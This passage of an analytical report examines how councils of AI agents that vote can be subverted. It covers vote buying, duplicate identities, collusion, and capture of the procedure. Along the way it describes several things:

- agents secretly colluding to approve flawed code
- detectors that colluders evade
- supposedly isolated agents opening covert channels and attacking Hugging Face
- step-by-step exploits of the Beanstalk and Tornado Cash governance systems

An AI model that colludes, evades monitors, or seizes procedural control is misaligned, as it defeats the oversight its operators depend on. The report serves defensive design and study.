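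Hota and Jokinen describe agents forming alliances and betraying trust, but the agents had no private preferences beyond earning points. There is therefore no sincere ballot to compare against, and no way to tell whether a returned vote repaid a favour or endorsed a good proposal. The voting also suggests that the agents were not shrewd players. If all ten agents had voted for themselves, each would have earned five points, more than most could expect from a contested round, yet models in mixed groups voted for themselves between 3% and 44% of the time. The figures for same-model groups come from a single run per model and case.

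Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence of vote buying in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. In each round, five agents receive 20 tokens each and choose how many to put into a shared fund. Every five rounds, they elect by plurality a manager who can punish or reward them. The prompt told agents to maximise their own earnings and mentioned that candidates could send private "deal messages", but it did not tell them to buy votes.

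In groups where every agent ran the same model and the manager was unpaid, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 20.0 private deal offers per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round), Qwen Plus made 12.0, and the other four models made none. When the manager earned a salary of five tokens a round, more of the models made offers.

| Model | Deal offers per 100 agent-rounds, no salary | With salary |
|---|---|---|
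| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from promise to reward, the parties kept only 18%, while voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. The low rate of kept deals gives designers little reassurance, because nothing in the game enforced them, and a buyer who pays only after a voter votes as agreed loses nothing when the voter breaks the deal.

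The agents were also poor at the simplest form of strategic voting. Incumbents won all 27 elections in same-model groups and 44 of 48 in mixed groups, typically because the challengers split the opposing vote. Voters who wanted a change could have united behind one challenger, as the ninth agent does with B's supporters.

Seyedin and colleagues ran only five trials of each setup and report no measure of variation. They also haven't checked their automatic sorting of private messages against human judgement. The large increases from zero are more believable than the small differences between models. Newer models may behave differently.

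Neither experiment measures strategic voting in the strict sense, where a voter's true ranking is known and its ballot departs from it. The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues would measure this by pairing 600 small elections with four prompts, which ask the model to vote sincerely, get the best result it can, remember that honest voting matters, or act as an expert in voting theory. It also counts insincere ballots that gain nothing, so that erratic voting isn't mistaken for strategy. The paper reports results only for baselines such as the random ballot, not for any language model. How often language models vote strategically without being told to therefore remains unmeasured.

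Experiments with other mechanisms suggest that theory alone won't predict whether agents will report their preferences honestly. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two models bid under the same rules, which made an honest bid the best policy. Llama 4 Scout won with its true value in all 30 trials, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in one. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studied systems that assign applicants to places from ranked lists. The agents reported their preferences truthfully more often than human subjects had in comparable experiments. But one system that rewards honesty in theory did not always produce more truthful reports than another without that guarantee.

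Agents can also vote in blocs when nobody has anything to gain. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of 9 to 25 agents from several model families elect a leader, with no reward for favouring anyone. When agents could see one another's model family, patterns of agreement followed the family labels, even when the researchers shuffled the labels to make them false. This stopped when the researchers hid the labels. Seyedin and colleagues found that revealing model names did not change contributions to the shared fund, but those contributions were already near their ceiling. An auditor who finds agents voting together therefore can't infer a bribe or a bargain from that alone.

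## Duplicate, correlated and colluding voters

Suppose the council votes seven to two to release the change, which then deletes customer records. The contractor who wrote the change may have run five of the seven agents that voted yes under different names, which is a Sybil attack. The seven may instead be honest agents that run on the same model and missed the same bug. Or they may be separate agents that secretly agreed to vote for the release, which is collusion. It differs from open vote trading because the other members don't know about the agreement.

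The tally is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Checking who operates each agent would expose the contractor's duplicates. It does nothing about a blind spot that honest agents share. Mixing models helps with that, but it doesn't stop agents from making a secret deal.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

All three failures undermine the main reason for asking nine agents about a fact, which is that nine votes should contain more evidence than one. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when they do. His jury theorem covers votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose the voters' errors are independent and each voter is right with the same probability p. If p is above one half, a majority of three or more voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is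 below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

For an odd number of voters n, the chance of a correct majority is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where k is the number of correct votes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. Take again the nine agents that vote on whether the change deletes records, each right 70% of the time. At least five must be right, so the sum has five terms:

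- five correct votes: 126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴ = 0.172
- six: 84 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3³ = 0.267
- seven: 36 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3² = 0.267
- eight: 9 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3 = 0.156
- nine: 0.7⁹ = 0.040

The total is about 0.90, or 90%.

If the agents are instead perfect copies that always give the same answer, all nine are right or all nine are wrong. The majority is then right 70% of the time, and the company has paid for eight redundant votes. Real agents that share a model probably fall between perfect copies and independent voters. If they all gave the same answer on half of all questions and answered independently on the other half, the majority would be right 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 80% of the time. The tally doesn't show how independent the agents are, and even a unanimous vote could come from perfect copies, which always agree. Johnson hopes that open participation will attract reviewers built on different models,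 but his curation protocol doesn't require it.

An attacker who controls some of the seats does more damage than a shared blind spot. If three of the nine seats always vote for the wrong answer, at least five of the six honest agents must be right for the majority to be right. The chance of that is 6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 + 0.7⁶ = 0.303 + 0.118, or about 42%.

| Seats that always vote wrongly | Honest agents that must be right | Chance of a correct majority |
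|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 90% |
| 1 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 65% |
| 3 | 5 of 6 | 42% |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 17% |

Two hostile seats are enough to make the council do worse than a single honest agent. This holds whether the seats belong to duplicates, colluders or bribed members.

If the six honest agents are perfect copies, however, three hostile seats do not lower the group's accuracy. The copies are all right together 70% of the time, and their six votes then beat the other three. Copies therefore offer some protection against a hostile minority, but an attacker who finds one argument or hidden instruction that fools their model wins all six votes at once. If the agents are independent, the attacker has to fool several models, but not all six.

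### Why separate identities are hard to guarantee

Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that strangers can do little to stop one party from posing as many. He modelled a network in which participants know one another only through messages. Each honest participant presents one identity, such as a cryptographic key, while a dishonest one may present several. Without a trusted authority, a participant can test a newcomer directly or rely on previously accepted members to vouch for the newcomer.

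A direct test has to demand something that one party could not do twice at once, such as solving a hard computing puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. Suppose the council admits any agent whose operator solves a puzzle that takes a small firm's only server an hour. A contractor with thirty such servers gets thirty votes. A harder puzzle would shut out the small firm before it stopped the contractor. The council must also test everyone at the same time, or the contractor can finish one puzzle, reuse the server for the next and add identities without limit.

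If a newcomer needs only three members to vouch for it, three dishonest members can admit as many fake ones as they like. Even an attacker with the resources for only one identity can get several admitted if honest members don't coordinate their tests. Among 30 honest members, it can present a different identity to each of ten groups of three, one group at a time. Each group vouches for the identity it tested, so all ten are admitted.

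Douceur concluded that a group without an authority can prevent one participant from posing as many only if participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests identities at the same time, and each identity must be vouched for by more participants than are dishonest. He considered these conditions unrealistic in a large system. A skill test wouldn't help AI agents either, since one capable model can take it under any number of names.

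How much duplicate voters matter depends on who runs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish systems governed by one organisation, systems shared by several organisations under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company that starts all nine agents can count them. It still has to worry about shared errors and collusion, but Douceur's problem arises when suppliers and customers can add their own agents.

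### What identity checks, stakes and newcomer limits buy

With *identity checks*, the council can limit each verified operator to one vote, so an attacker must find more operators to gain more votes. The reliability of a check depends on the authority behind it. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification depends on giving each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered no method for ensuring this. A contractor who registers five companies could pass five careless checks. Even a successful check only identifies an agent's operator and doesn't show whether two real operators are working together.

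*Stakes* are deposits that operators must put down for each seat. Suppose the deposit is $5,000, all nine established members oppose the release, and the contractor would earn $30,000 from it. The contractor could outvote the council with ten new seats, which would tie up $50,000. If the council returns deposits after the vote and has a 10% chance of catching the duplicates and keeping the money, the contractor's expected loss is only $5,000. A nonrefundable fee of $5,000 per seat would make the attack unprofitable, but honest operators would also have to pay it, and it would not stop someone who stood to gain $100,000.

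*Newcomer limits* delay attackers. Newcomers to Johnson's protocol start with a small vote and in a low-stakes queue, so an attacker must wait and do acceptable work under every name before any of them gains much influence. The protocol also caps the weight of any single agent, but Johnson acknowledges that an attacker can get around this by spreading influence over several identities, each below the cap. His protection against newcomers therefore depends on how much effort it takes to build a good record, and an AI agent may need very little.

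### Building a good record and spending it

An attacker can earn influence by behaving well, then use it in the vote it cares about. In Johnson's protocol, an agent's score is roughly the share of its past votes that matched the final decision. If the contractor's agent votes on 98 changes to help pages and matches the decision every time, its score reaches 99%. At $1 of computing per vote, this record costs the contractor $98, and the flawed release is worth $30,000 to it.

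The agent now votes for the release. If the release fails, this one mismatch lowers the score to 98%. If the release passes, the vote matches the final decision, so the score rises. A bloc that wins dishonest votes would gain weight in the same way, while honest members who opposed it would lose weight.

Johnson's simulation corrects for this by heavily penalizing every agent that approved an item if a dispute later overturns it. This works for a false entry in a knowledge base, which editors can remove. But a penalty can't restore deleted customer records, and the contractor may have abandoned the identity before the penalty is applied.

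In the simulation, 5 of the 100 agents in the milder scenario and 10 in the harsher one "build trust, then exploit". Johnson reports results only for the whole population, so the results don't show how much damage these agents did. His argument that honest agents end up with higher scores assumes that they already hold most of the voting weight, and he acknowledges that this is circular.

The council could keep separate records for different kinds of decision, so that good votes on help pages earn no extra weight on releases. Johnson leaves this to future work. It would make the attack harder, because the contractor would first have to vote well on real releases. But the record would still be tied to a name, and an operator can replace the model voting under that name overnight.

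### Experiments on collusion

Colluding agents may have different operators and clean records, so identity checks and reputation offer little protection. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested a situation close to the council's. Groups of three to eight agents, all running the open model Qwen3-14B, discussed a case publicly for four rounds and then voted between two options, one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 runs, the researchers secretly told some agents to steer the group towards the other option without anyone noticing. If there were two or more colluders, they shared a private channel. In another version, the group was a review board and the colluders had to get it to approve code with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check.

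The collusion succeeded in 412 of the 1,000 committee runs and 316 of the 504 code reviews. Mohsin and Rahman counted an attempt as successful when every colluder voted for the target option, even if the group still made the right decision. Agents given the same instruction but told to act alone voted for the target in 43% of runs, about as often as agents with partners, which suggests that the instruction mattered more than having a partner.

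In other runs, the researchers told agents about the scheme and let them choose whether to join. By a loose count, which includes any agent that agreed in private or voted for the target, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Only 674 both agreed in private and voted for the target. These agents all ran on a small model, and larger models may be less willing to join.

Agents can also start to collude without being asked to. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing agents that are supposed to cooperate, found that giving otherwise benign agents a private channel can increase collusion. Auditing that channel and verifying the agents' claims both reduced collusion significantly.

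*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied what happens once collusion has formed. Two agents repeatedly checked each other's work on computer code. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the channel between them was too short to carry one. An agent that followed the rules therefore had to reject everything, while the reward favoured acceptance. Cahyono took 45 pairs, 15 for each of three models, that had already accepted each other's work twice against the rules, then changed one condition at a time.

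After the pairs received notice that the rewards had stopped, both agents still accepted in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Replacing one agent didn't solve the problem while the rewards continued.

| Model | Collusion re-formed within five episodes, one agent replaced | Both agents replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 |
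| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Stopping the reward and wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion. Lengthening the channel so that complete logs would fit also ended it. The agents that had colluded then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work that Cahyono had deliberately made faulty.

The agents in Cahyono's experiment had adapted to a rule they couldn't satisfy, and the work they accepted was usually correct, so "collusion" is a harsh word for what they did. The experiment involved no vote, but its result still matters for a council that catches two members waiving a check for each other. If the council replaces one of them and leaves the other's memory and incentives in place, the newcomer may soon learn the same habit.

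### Detecting collusion

A monitor can read what the agents write or, if it has access to the models, use a probe to measure their internal activity. A probe is a small program trained to recognise patterns in the numbers a model computes as it writes. Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen guilty case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

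Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committee discussions, then applied them to blackjack games in which colluding agents passed signals in public. On each of four models, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples, caught only 11 of 20 collusion runs.

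Mohsin and Rahman argue that such scores make detection look easier than it is. Their simplest objection is that a high score may come too late for the council to act. A rule that flags any group in which someone voted for the colluders' option reaches 0.99 after the vote but is useless before it. They therefore measured how many of the 1,000 committee attempts each detector caught before the vote, using a threshold that flagged 1% of the runs without collusion.

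| Detector | Attempts caught before the vote |
|---|---|
| Rule that looks for votes for the target | 0% |
| Program that tracks every agent's public position | 5% |
| Rose and colleagues' probe | 7% |
| Better of two language models reading the discussion | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices to join or refuse | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers among its innocent examples | 86% |

The discussion contained little evidence of collusion, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the target before the vote. Most of these attempts failed, and they made up only 19% of the successful ones. A language model reading the same discussion caught five times as many attempts as the program that tracks public positions, so tone or wording must contain some further evidence. Mohsin and Rahman therefore go too far in treating that program as an upper limit on what a reader could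 learn from the discussion.

The 86% is also less impressive than it looks. To find out what the probes were detecting, Mohsin and Rahman included agents that received the same secret instruction as the colluders but refused it. Rose and colleagues' method, retrained on the new data, did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). The strongest probe separated them perfectly at first, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the text the model processed. The probe was mostly detecting that an agent had received a corrupt instruction. This is useful if an outsider has tampered with an agent and nobody can see its instructions, but a council that expelled agents on this evidence could expel one that had refused to collude.

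False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose the council holds 200 votes a year and members collude in one of them. With the 86% catch rate and 1% false-alarm rate, a detector would average about two false alarms and fewer than one true alarm a year. Colluders can also hide better if they know about the monitor. When Mohsin and Rahman told the agents about it and told the colluders to evade it, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 55% under one scoring method. A council that rents models through another company's interface usually can't inspect the models' internal activity at all.

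Detectors that work on instructed collusion may miss collusion that arises without instruction. Rose and colleagues found that agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 uninstructed episodes, and that probes developed on instructed collusion carried over only partly. In another set of uninstructed episodes, from the study whose game Cahyono adapted, agents discussed the collusion openly. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing on these episodes (0.50), while a simple word-counting program reached 0.89. A council that can run both probes and text monitors has reason to do so, since each missed collusion that the other could detect.

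### Testing whether agents are really separate

A designer may try to prevent collusion by giving agents no way to communicate, but the agents can still find one. OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which it meant tens of thousands of agents to work independently, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). In August 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had reached one another through an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood Research, which investigated jointly with METR, states that they took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment.

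These agents weren't voting, and their task rewarded skill at breaking into systems, so the case doesn't show how often council members would find a hidden channel. It does show that a design document is poor evidence that agents are isolated. A company that trusts a vote because of the jury theorem has to test the separation it relies on. One simple check is to place a harmless random code in one agent's files and watch whether it appears in another agent's messages or memory. If it appears, the agents have a channel that the designers didn't intend. A negative result doesn't rule out a channel, because the code may never have passed through it. Copies of one model can also make the same mistake without communicating.

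## Procedural capture: control of the agenda, the timing and the offices

Procedural capture means gaining control of what a group votes on, when it votes, who votes or which rule applies. An attacker with this control can get the decision they want even when the agents are separate, honest and sincere. The attacker doesn't have to change any ballots, and the record may show a full quorum and a correct count.

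Every procedure gives someone some control over the agenda, the timing or the offices, because someone has to list the options and someone has to close the vote. A party captures the procedure when it gets a result that the agreed procedure would not have produced, either by taking this control without the members' consent or by using it for a purpose they didn't authorize.

### Points of entry

The contractor who wants the council to release a flawed change tonight could try any part of the procedure.

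| Part of the procedure | How the contractor could use it |
|---|---|
| Options and their order | Keep the audit off the list, or choose which two options meet first |
| Quorum | Call the vote while opponents are offline but enough agents remain to make it binding |
| Deadlines | Submit 900 changed files an hour before the vote closes |
| Eligibility | Get the security agent suspended over an alleged conflict of interest |
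| Emergency powers | Label the release an urgent security fix, so that a faster rule applies |
| Amendment rules | First pass a dull-looking change to the way the council approves releases |
| Appeals | Have the release take effect before anyone can object |
| The agent that runs the process | Tamper with the agent that lists options and closes the vote |

Whoever calls a vote can change the result by holding it when some agents are absent, as long as enough remain for a quorum. In the first worked vote, nine agents ranked three options: A (release now), B (audit first) and C (cancel). Four ranked them A, B, C, three ranked them B, A, C and two ranked them C, B, A. With everyone present, B won the run-off by five to four. If the quorum is five and someone calls the vote while the two supporters of C are offline, A wins outright with four of seven votes. Agents can drop out for ordinary reasons,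 such as a slow server. In MIT Media Lab's file-sharing round, one of the three models timed out and the site still declared a winner.

The agent that runs the process may hold several of these powers at once. Suppose a tenth agent serves as the council's secretary. It lists the options, summarises the debate and closes the vote, but doesn't vote itself, so a tester who examines only the voters will overlook it. It could leave the audit off the list, shorten and soften the security agent's warning, or close the vote while A is ahead.

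### Lawful changes, convenience and obstruction

The definition is hard to apply when everyone stays within the rules. Suppose five of the nine agents vote, as the amendment rule requires, to let the council release changes with one day less notice. This is ordinary government because the four who lost had agreed to the amendment rule, though they may hate the result, and a different majority can reverse it next week.

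If the same five instead decide that only they may propose changes from now on, and that repealing this rule takes eight votes, they will keep control even after they lose their majority. This is capture, although they broke no rule. It helps to check whether a later majority could undo the change by the same means. That check isn't conclusive, because some rules should be hard to repeal, such as a ban on deleting customer records without a backup. Someone still has to judge whose interests a rule protects, which can't be done by formula. The ban protects every member's interests, whereas the monopoly on proposals protects the agents that voted for it.

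A chair who takes the shortest document first to save time may decide the result without intending to. An attacker who knows about this habit can exploit it by padding one document and trimming another. A tester should therefore look for places where the order of documents can change the result, whatever the chair's motives.

A flood of valid objections is harder to classify. Suppose a member files 40 objections to the proposed audit plan, and each one identifies a real defect. If the council must settle every objection before it votes and each takes 15 minutes, the work takes ten hours. The midnight deadline passes before the vote, and the software ships by default. An honest and thorough reviewer could have filed the same 40 objections, so the council has to judge capture by whether the member held back known defects until the last day and whether it refuses to let the council handle similar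 objections together. A limit on objections would stop the obstruction, but it would also prevent an honest reviewer from raising every defect.

A flood of proposals can also hide a malicious one. In October 2023 an attacker took over Synthetify, an inactive DAO (a token-governed organisation). According to Neodyme, the attacker spent three months on the attack and used spam proposals to see whether anyone would react and to distract the members. The malicious proposal looked like more spam and passed without opposition.

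### Control of the agenda

Even a chair who lists every option and counts every ballot honestly can sometimes choose the winner. Suppose three of the nine agents rank the options A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Six agents prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. Whichever option the council chooses, six members prefer the same alternative. This pattern is a voting cycle, which Condorcet described in the same work as his jury theorem.

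The council votes first between two of the options, then between the winner and the remaining option. The final result depends on which two options it votes on first.

| First vote | Second vote | Result if all vote sincerely | Result if all look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B: A wins 6–3 | A against C: C wins 6–3 | C | B |
| B against C: B wins 6–3 | B against A: A wins 6–3 | A | C |
| A against C: C wins 6–3 | C against B: B wins 6–3 | B | A |

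When everyone votes sincerely, the option that enters last wins, because the first vote has removed the only option that could beat it. The contractor wants a release, so it needs the chair to hold the first vote between the audit and cancellation. If the chair takes the shortest documents first, the contractor only has to make the release document the longest.

Voters can resist by looking ahead. In the first order, the agents that rank the options A, B, C can foresee that A will lose to C in the second vote. If they back B in the first vote instead, B wins 6–3 and then beats C 6–3, so they get their second choice rather than their last. But even if all nine agents look ahead, each option still wins under one of the three orders, so the chair can get the result it wants by picking a different order. Seyedin and colleagues' agents couldn't unite behind one challenger to an incumbent, which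 suggests that a chair facing similar models could assume they would vote sincerely.

If nine voters rank three options at random, a cycle appears about 8% of the time. Real rankings aren't random, and they can't form a cycle if they are single-peaked, as they were in the median-rule example. In this cycle, three agents rank the audit last, so not all the agents see it as a compromise between release and cancellation.

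A chair who chooses the options can change the result even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. In the earlier vote with four, three and two agents, B beats A by five to four and C by seven to two, so B wins in any order. If the chair leaves B off the list, A beats C by seven to two. A chair can also change the result by adding options. If five agents favour the audit and four favour release, the audit wins a count of first choices. If the chair splits the audit into an internal and an external one, its supporters may divide three to two, and release would then win with four.

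AI voters also respond to how a chair presents a proposal, as they did with the removal law in Rehm's fishery experiment. To measure a chair's power, a tester can collect each voter's full ranking of the options before anyone sets the agenda, then calculate the winner under every voting order and with each option left out.

### Beanstalk: borrowed votes and an emergency rule

The clearest records of procedural capture come from DAOs, where the blockchain preserves every step. The DAO Beanstalk issued a digital currency, the Bean, meant to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited approved assets received voting power, called Stalk. An emergency rule let a proposal take effect after only 24 hours if two thirds of all Stalk supported it. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the rule was meant to allow fast repairs and adjustments in volatile periods.

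Beanstalk's three creators explained the attack to users at a town hall on the day it happened, 17 April 2022. Together with Immunefi's *Hack Analysis*, which reconstructs the transaction, their account gives this sequence:

1. A few days earlier, the attacker deposited about 212,000 Beans. This gave it the 0.1% of Stalk that a member needed to make a proposal.
2. On 16 April it filed two proposals. Both appeared to donate 250,000 Beans to Ukraine, and the creators took them for the same proposal filed twice.
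3. Just over 24 hours later, the attacker borrowed $1 billion through a flash loan. The borrower takes and repays such a loan within one blockchain transaction. If the repayment fails, so does the whole transaction, and the lender therefore asks for no collateral.
4. It turned the money into approved assets and deposited them. The deposit itself raised its voting power, so it never had to cast a separate vote.
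5. With about 67% of all Stalk, it invoked the emergency rule. Its proposal took effect at once and sent the deposited assets to the attacker, which repaid the loan.

*Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022), the development team's official statement, puts the theft at about $77 million in users' assets. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on DAOs, puts the attacker's profit at about $76 million and the total damage at about $182 million. The larger figure probably includes the Beans, which became worthless.

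Beanstalk's emergency rule failed in how it measured support. It counted voting power at the moment of execution, regardless of how long anyone had held it. According to CoinDesk (2022), the project leads wrote that Beanstalk "did not use a flash loan resistant measure" of the vote. The 24-hour delay ran before the attacker had any significant voting power. Members therefore had a day to examine an odd proposal that seemed to have no chance of passing, but no time to respond once it passed. A delay between the vote and its execution would have given them that time.

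Feichtinger and colleagues classify the attack as token control, in which an attacker uses a large holding of voting tokens to pass a malicious proposal. In this report's terms, it combined vote manipulation, through borrowed votes, with procedural capture, through the use of an emergency power to empty the treasury. The attacker needed both because it had to repay the loan within the transaction, so it could not have held its votes through a longer ballot.

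The creators also said that the attacker could acquire so much Stalk at once because the share of Beanstalk's assets in easily traded pools had grown dramatically in the previous week. A rule that was hard to exploit at launch had become easy to exploit without anyone changing it. An outside audit by Omniscia hadn't prevented the attack. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Omniscia maintained the exploited code differed from the code it had reviewed. The creators replied that the emergency function had been there since launch.

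Afterwards Beanstalk's creators used their owner privileges to pause the system and remove on-chain governance. Its documentation describes an arrangement in which members vote, but changing the code requires signatures from five of nine key holders, which makes those nine positions targets as well.

A council of AI agents could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose its emergency rule requires votes from two thirds of the seats active at the time of the vote, and all nine established members oppose the release. An operator who can register 18 new agents would hold 18 of 27 seats, exactly two thirds, and could approve the release and shut the new agents down a minute later.

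### Tornado Cash: code that changed after the vote

Tornado Cash is a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Its members vote on proposals written as small programs with published code. In May 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal and, according to Neodyme, claimed that it used the same logic as an older one. It was a copy of the older proposal, except for an added function that let the program destroy itself.

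The members approved the proposal. Composable Security's *Understanding the Tornado Cash Governance Attack*, a reconstruction by a firm that audits blockchain programs, explains how the attacker then replaced the approved code. The vote had approved an address on the blockchain, and the governance system would run whatever code it found there when someone triggered execution. A new program's address depends on its creator's address and on how many programs that creator has made. The attacker had used another program as the creator. After the vote, the attacker destroyed both programs and rebuilt the creator at its old address, which reset the count to zero. The next program it created therefore had the approved address but different code.

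The new code gave 10,000 votes to each account the attacker had prepared. CryptoPotato reports that there were about 700,000 legitimate votes, so 71 of these accounts were enough for a majority. Estimates of the theft range from about $750,000 (the security firm OpenZeppelin, 2023) to more than $2.1 million (CryptoPotato). The attacker then proposed to return control to the members. Fortune's *Hacker drained 1 million dollars from Tornado Cash governance system* (2023) reports that the proposal passed by an overwhelming majority, but the attacker held most of the votes, so the result is weak evidence of what the members wanted.

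This was procedural capture. Nothing tied the members' approval to the exact code they had seen, so the attacker could replace that code between the vote and execution. No voter in the first ballot was fake, bribed or insincere. The false description helped the attacker, but reading every line of the code would not have revealed the theft, because the attacker added it later. A careful reader might have noticed only the self-destruct function. Once the replacement code ran, the attacker could create votes at will and so had also captured eligibility.

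The nine-agent council has the same weakness if it approves a link to the change and the contractor can replace the file behind the link. Approving a cryptographic fingerprint of the file would fix this, because any alteration produces a different fingerprint.

### Mismatched proposals and unused vetoes

Proposals that do something other than what they describe are uncommon, but Tornado Cash wasn't the only case. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 10,000 executed DAO proposals and identified 69 with clear malicious intent, under 0.7% of the total. The affected projects have confirmed nine of the 69. Another 475 proposals reflected careless governance that kept voters from making an informed decision.

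To find these cases, Cai and colleagues simulate a proposal from start to finish and record what its code does. They then ask a language model to cite the passage in the description that justifies each action. This worked much better than asking whether the description and code matched overall. The method found 98.3% of mismatches, and 81.7% of its alarms were correct. It can run while members are still voting, but it would miss code that an attacker swaps in after the vote unless someone repeated the simulation just before execution.

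This kind of attack targets voters who rely on the description, as most human members of DAOs do. AI voters could read the code instead, an advantage over human voters. But reading it may not be enough, because many of Rehm's voters approved the removal law even after seeing the full program.

A person with a veto could block an attack that the voters miss. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) re-examines the 28 incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues collected and concludes that a different governance mechanism would have prevented 16 of them. Ten of the 16 were attacks by token acquisition, and five of those failed. The paper reports that in all five, a trusted party could veto proposals or refuse to certify them. Someone also had a veto during a successful attack, on Yuan Finance, but didn't use it.

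The link between vetoes and failed attacks is weaker than that summary suggests. Feichtinger and colleagues describe two failed attacks on Indexed Finance, another dormant DAO, in November 2023. The first attacker bought voting tokens, filed a proposal to seize the treasury, voted for it and sold the tokens, all within ten hours. The sale left the attacker with fewer tokens than a proposer needed, so anyone could have cancelled the proposal, but nobody did. The attack failed narrowly after one of the founders urged members to vote against it.

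Six days later, the second attacker bought enough tokens to win. By then the members had filed their own proposal to lock the treasury away permanently. Because they had filed it a day earlier, it would take effect first, and the attacker had bought its tokens too late to vote on it. The two sides negotiated, and the attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000. The members kept the treasury because their proposal was first in the queue and they were willing to destroy the money rather than let the attacker take it.

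These are human organisations with tradable votes, so their record is a guide to which steps to examine, but not to how often AI councils will suffer capture. Feichtinger and colleagues also found that audits concentrate on faults in code, while most real incidents exploited human or economic weaknesses. A company that has only had its voting software audited may therefore have a procedure that nobody has tested.

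### A charter and a mediator under pressure

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a small state to test whether AI agents seek procedural power on their own when a crisis offers an excuse, and whether rules can restrain them. The state had 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. Most ran on DeepSeek-R1, while the mediator ran on GPT-4o. Each run lasted ten legislative sessions and included two imposed crises: a 40% budget shortfall in the fourth session and a water shortage with rumours of favouritism in the ninth.

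The researchers varied the institutions. Under the minimal charter, a majority decided after debate, and enforcement was weak. The principled charter instructed legislators and the executive to guarantee the opposition access to the agenda, avoid manipulating procedure in favour of incumbents and put public welfare first. It also required a supermajority for procedural changes, and the simulation could block actions that broke the principles. In some runs, the mediator collected the legislators' positions and drafted a compromise for them to vote on.

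A program measured power-seeking by searching speeches, bills and media reports for language in eight categories, such as changing rules to weaken the opposition, bypassing the legislature or overusing emergency powers. It weighted each match by severity to produce a power-preservation index, on which lower scores are better.

| Institutions | Power-preservation index | Policies enacted |
|---|---|---|
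| Minimal charter, free debate | 1.85 | 2.0 |
| Principled charter, free debate | 0.92 | 6.0 |
| Principled charter, mediator | 0.45 | 9.0 |

The index fell by half with the charter and by about three quarters with both the charter and the mediator. Simulated citizens' welfare also improved, from −0.21 with neither to 0.05 with the charter and 0.18 with both. All three configurations used the same first-past-the-post elections.

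It is hard to say how much of this reflects the institutions, because Srinivasan and Patapati gave the agents dramatic personas with traumas, hidden agendas and trigger words. In the example they publish, the phrase "emergency powers" can push a legislator towards "temporary" authoritarian measures, and the legislator's stated breaking point is to call for such measures. In the fourth session, that legislator asked for authority to move funds without committee approval, and the index counted language that the persona had scripted. The experiment therefore tests whether institutions can calm agents that the researchers had primed to seize power, and doesn't show that ordinary agents would try to seize it.

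An index based on language also misses quiet manoeuvres, so a chair who politely puts the release last on the agenda would score zero. The mediator may lower the score without changing anyone's aims, because it replaces heated speeches with a neutral summary.

The statistics are weak too. Srinivasan and Patapati report averages over several runs but concede that the runs were few, and their published configuration file lists one run per combination. They give no figures for a mediator without the charter, so the mediator's effect on its own is unknown. The transcript they present as an example of the charter and mediator together has a file name that indicates the minimal charter. The large drop in the index is worth retesting with plain personas and a measure of actions, such as whether a bill moved power from the legislature to the executive.

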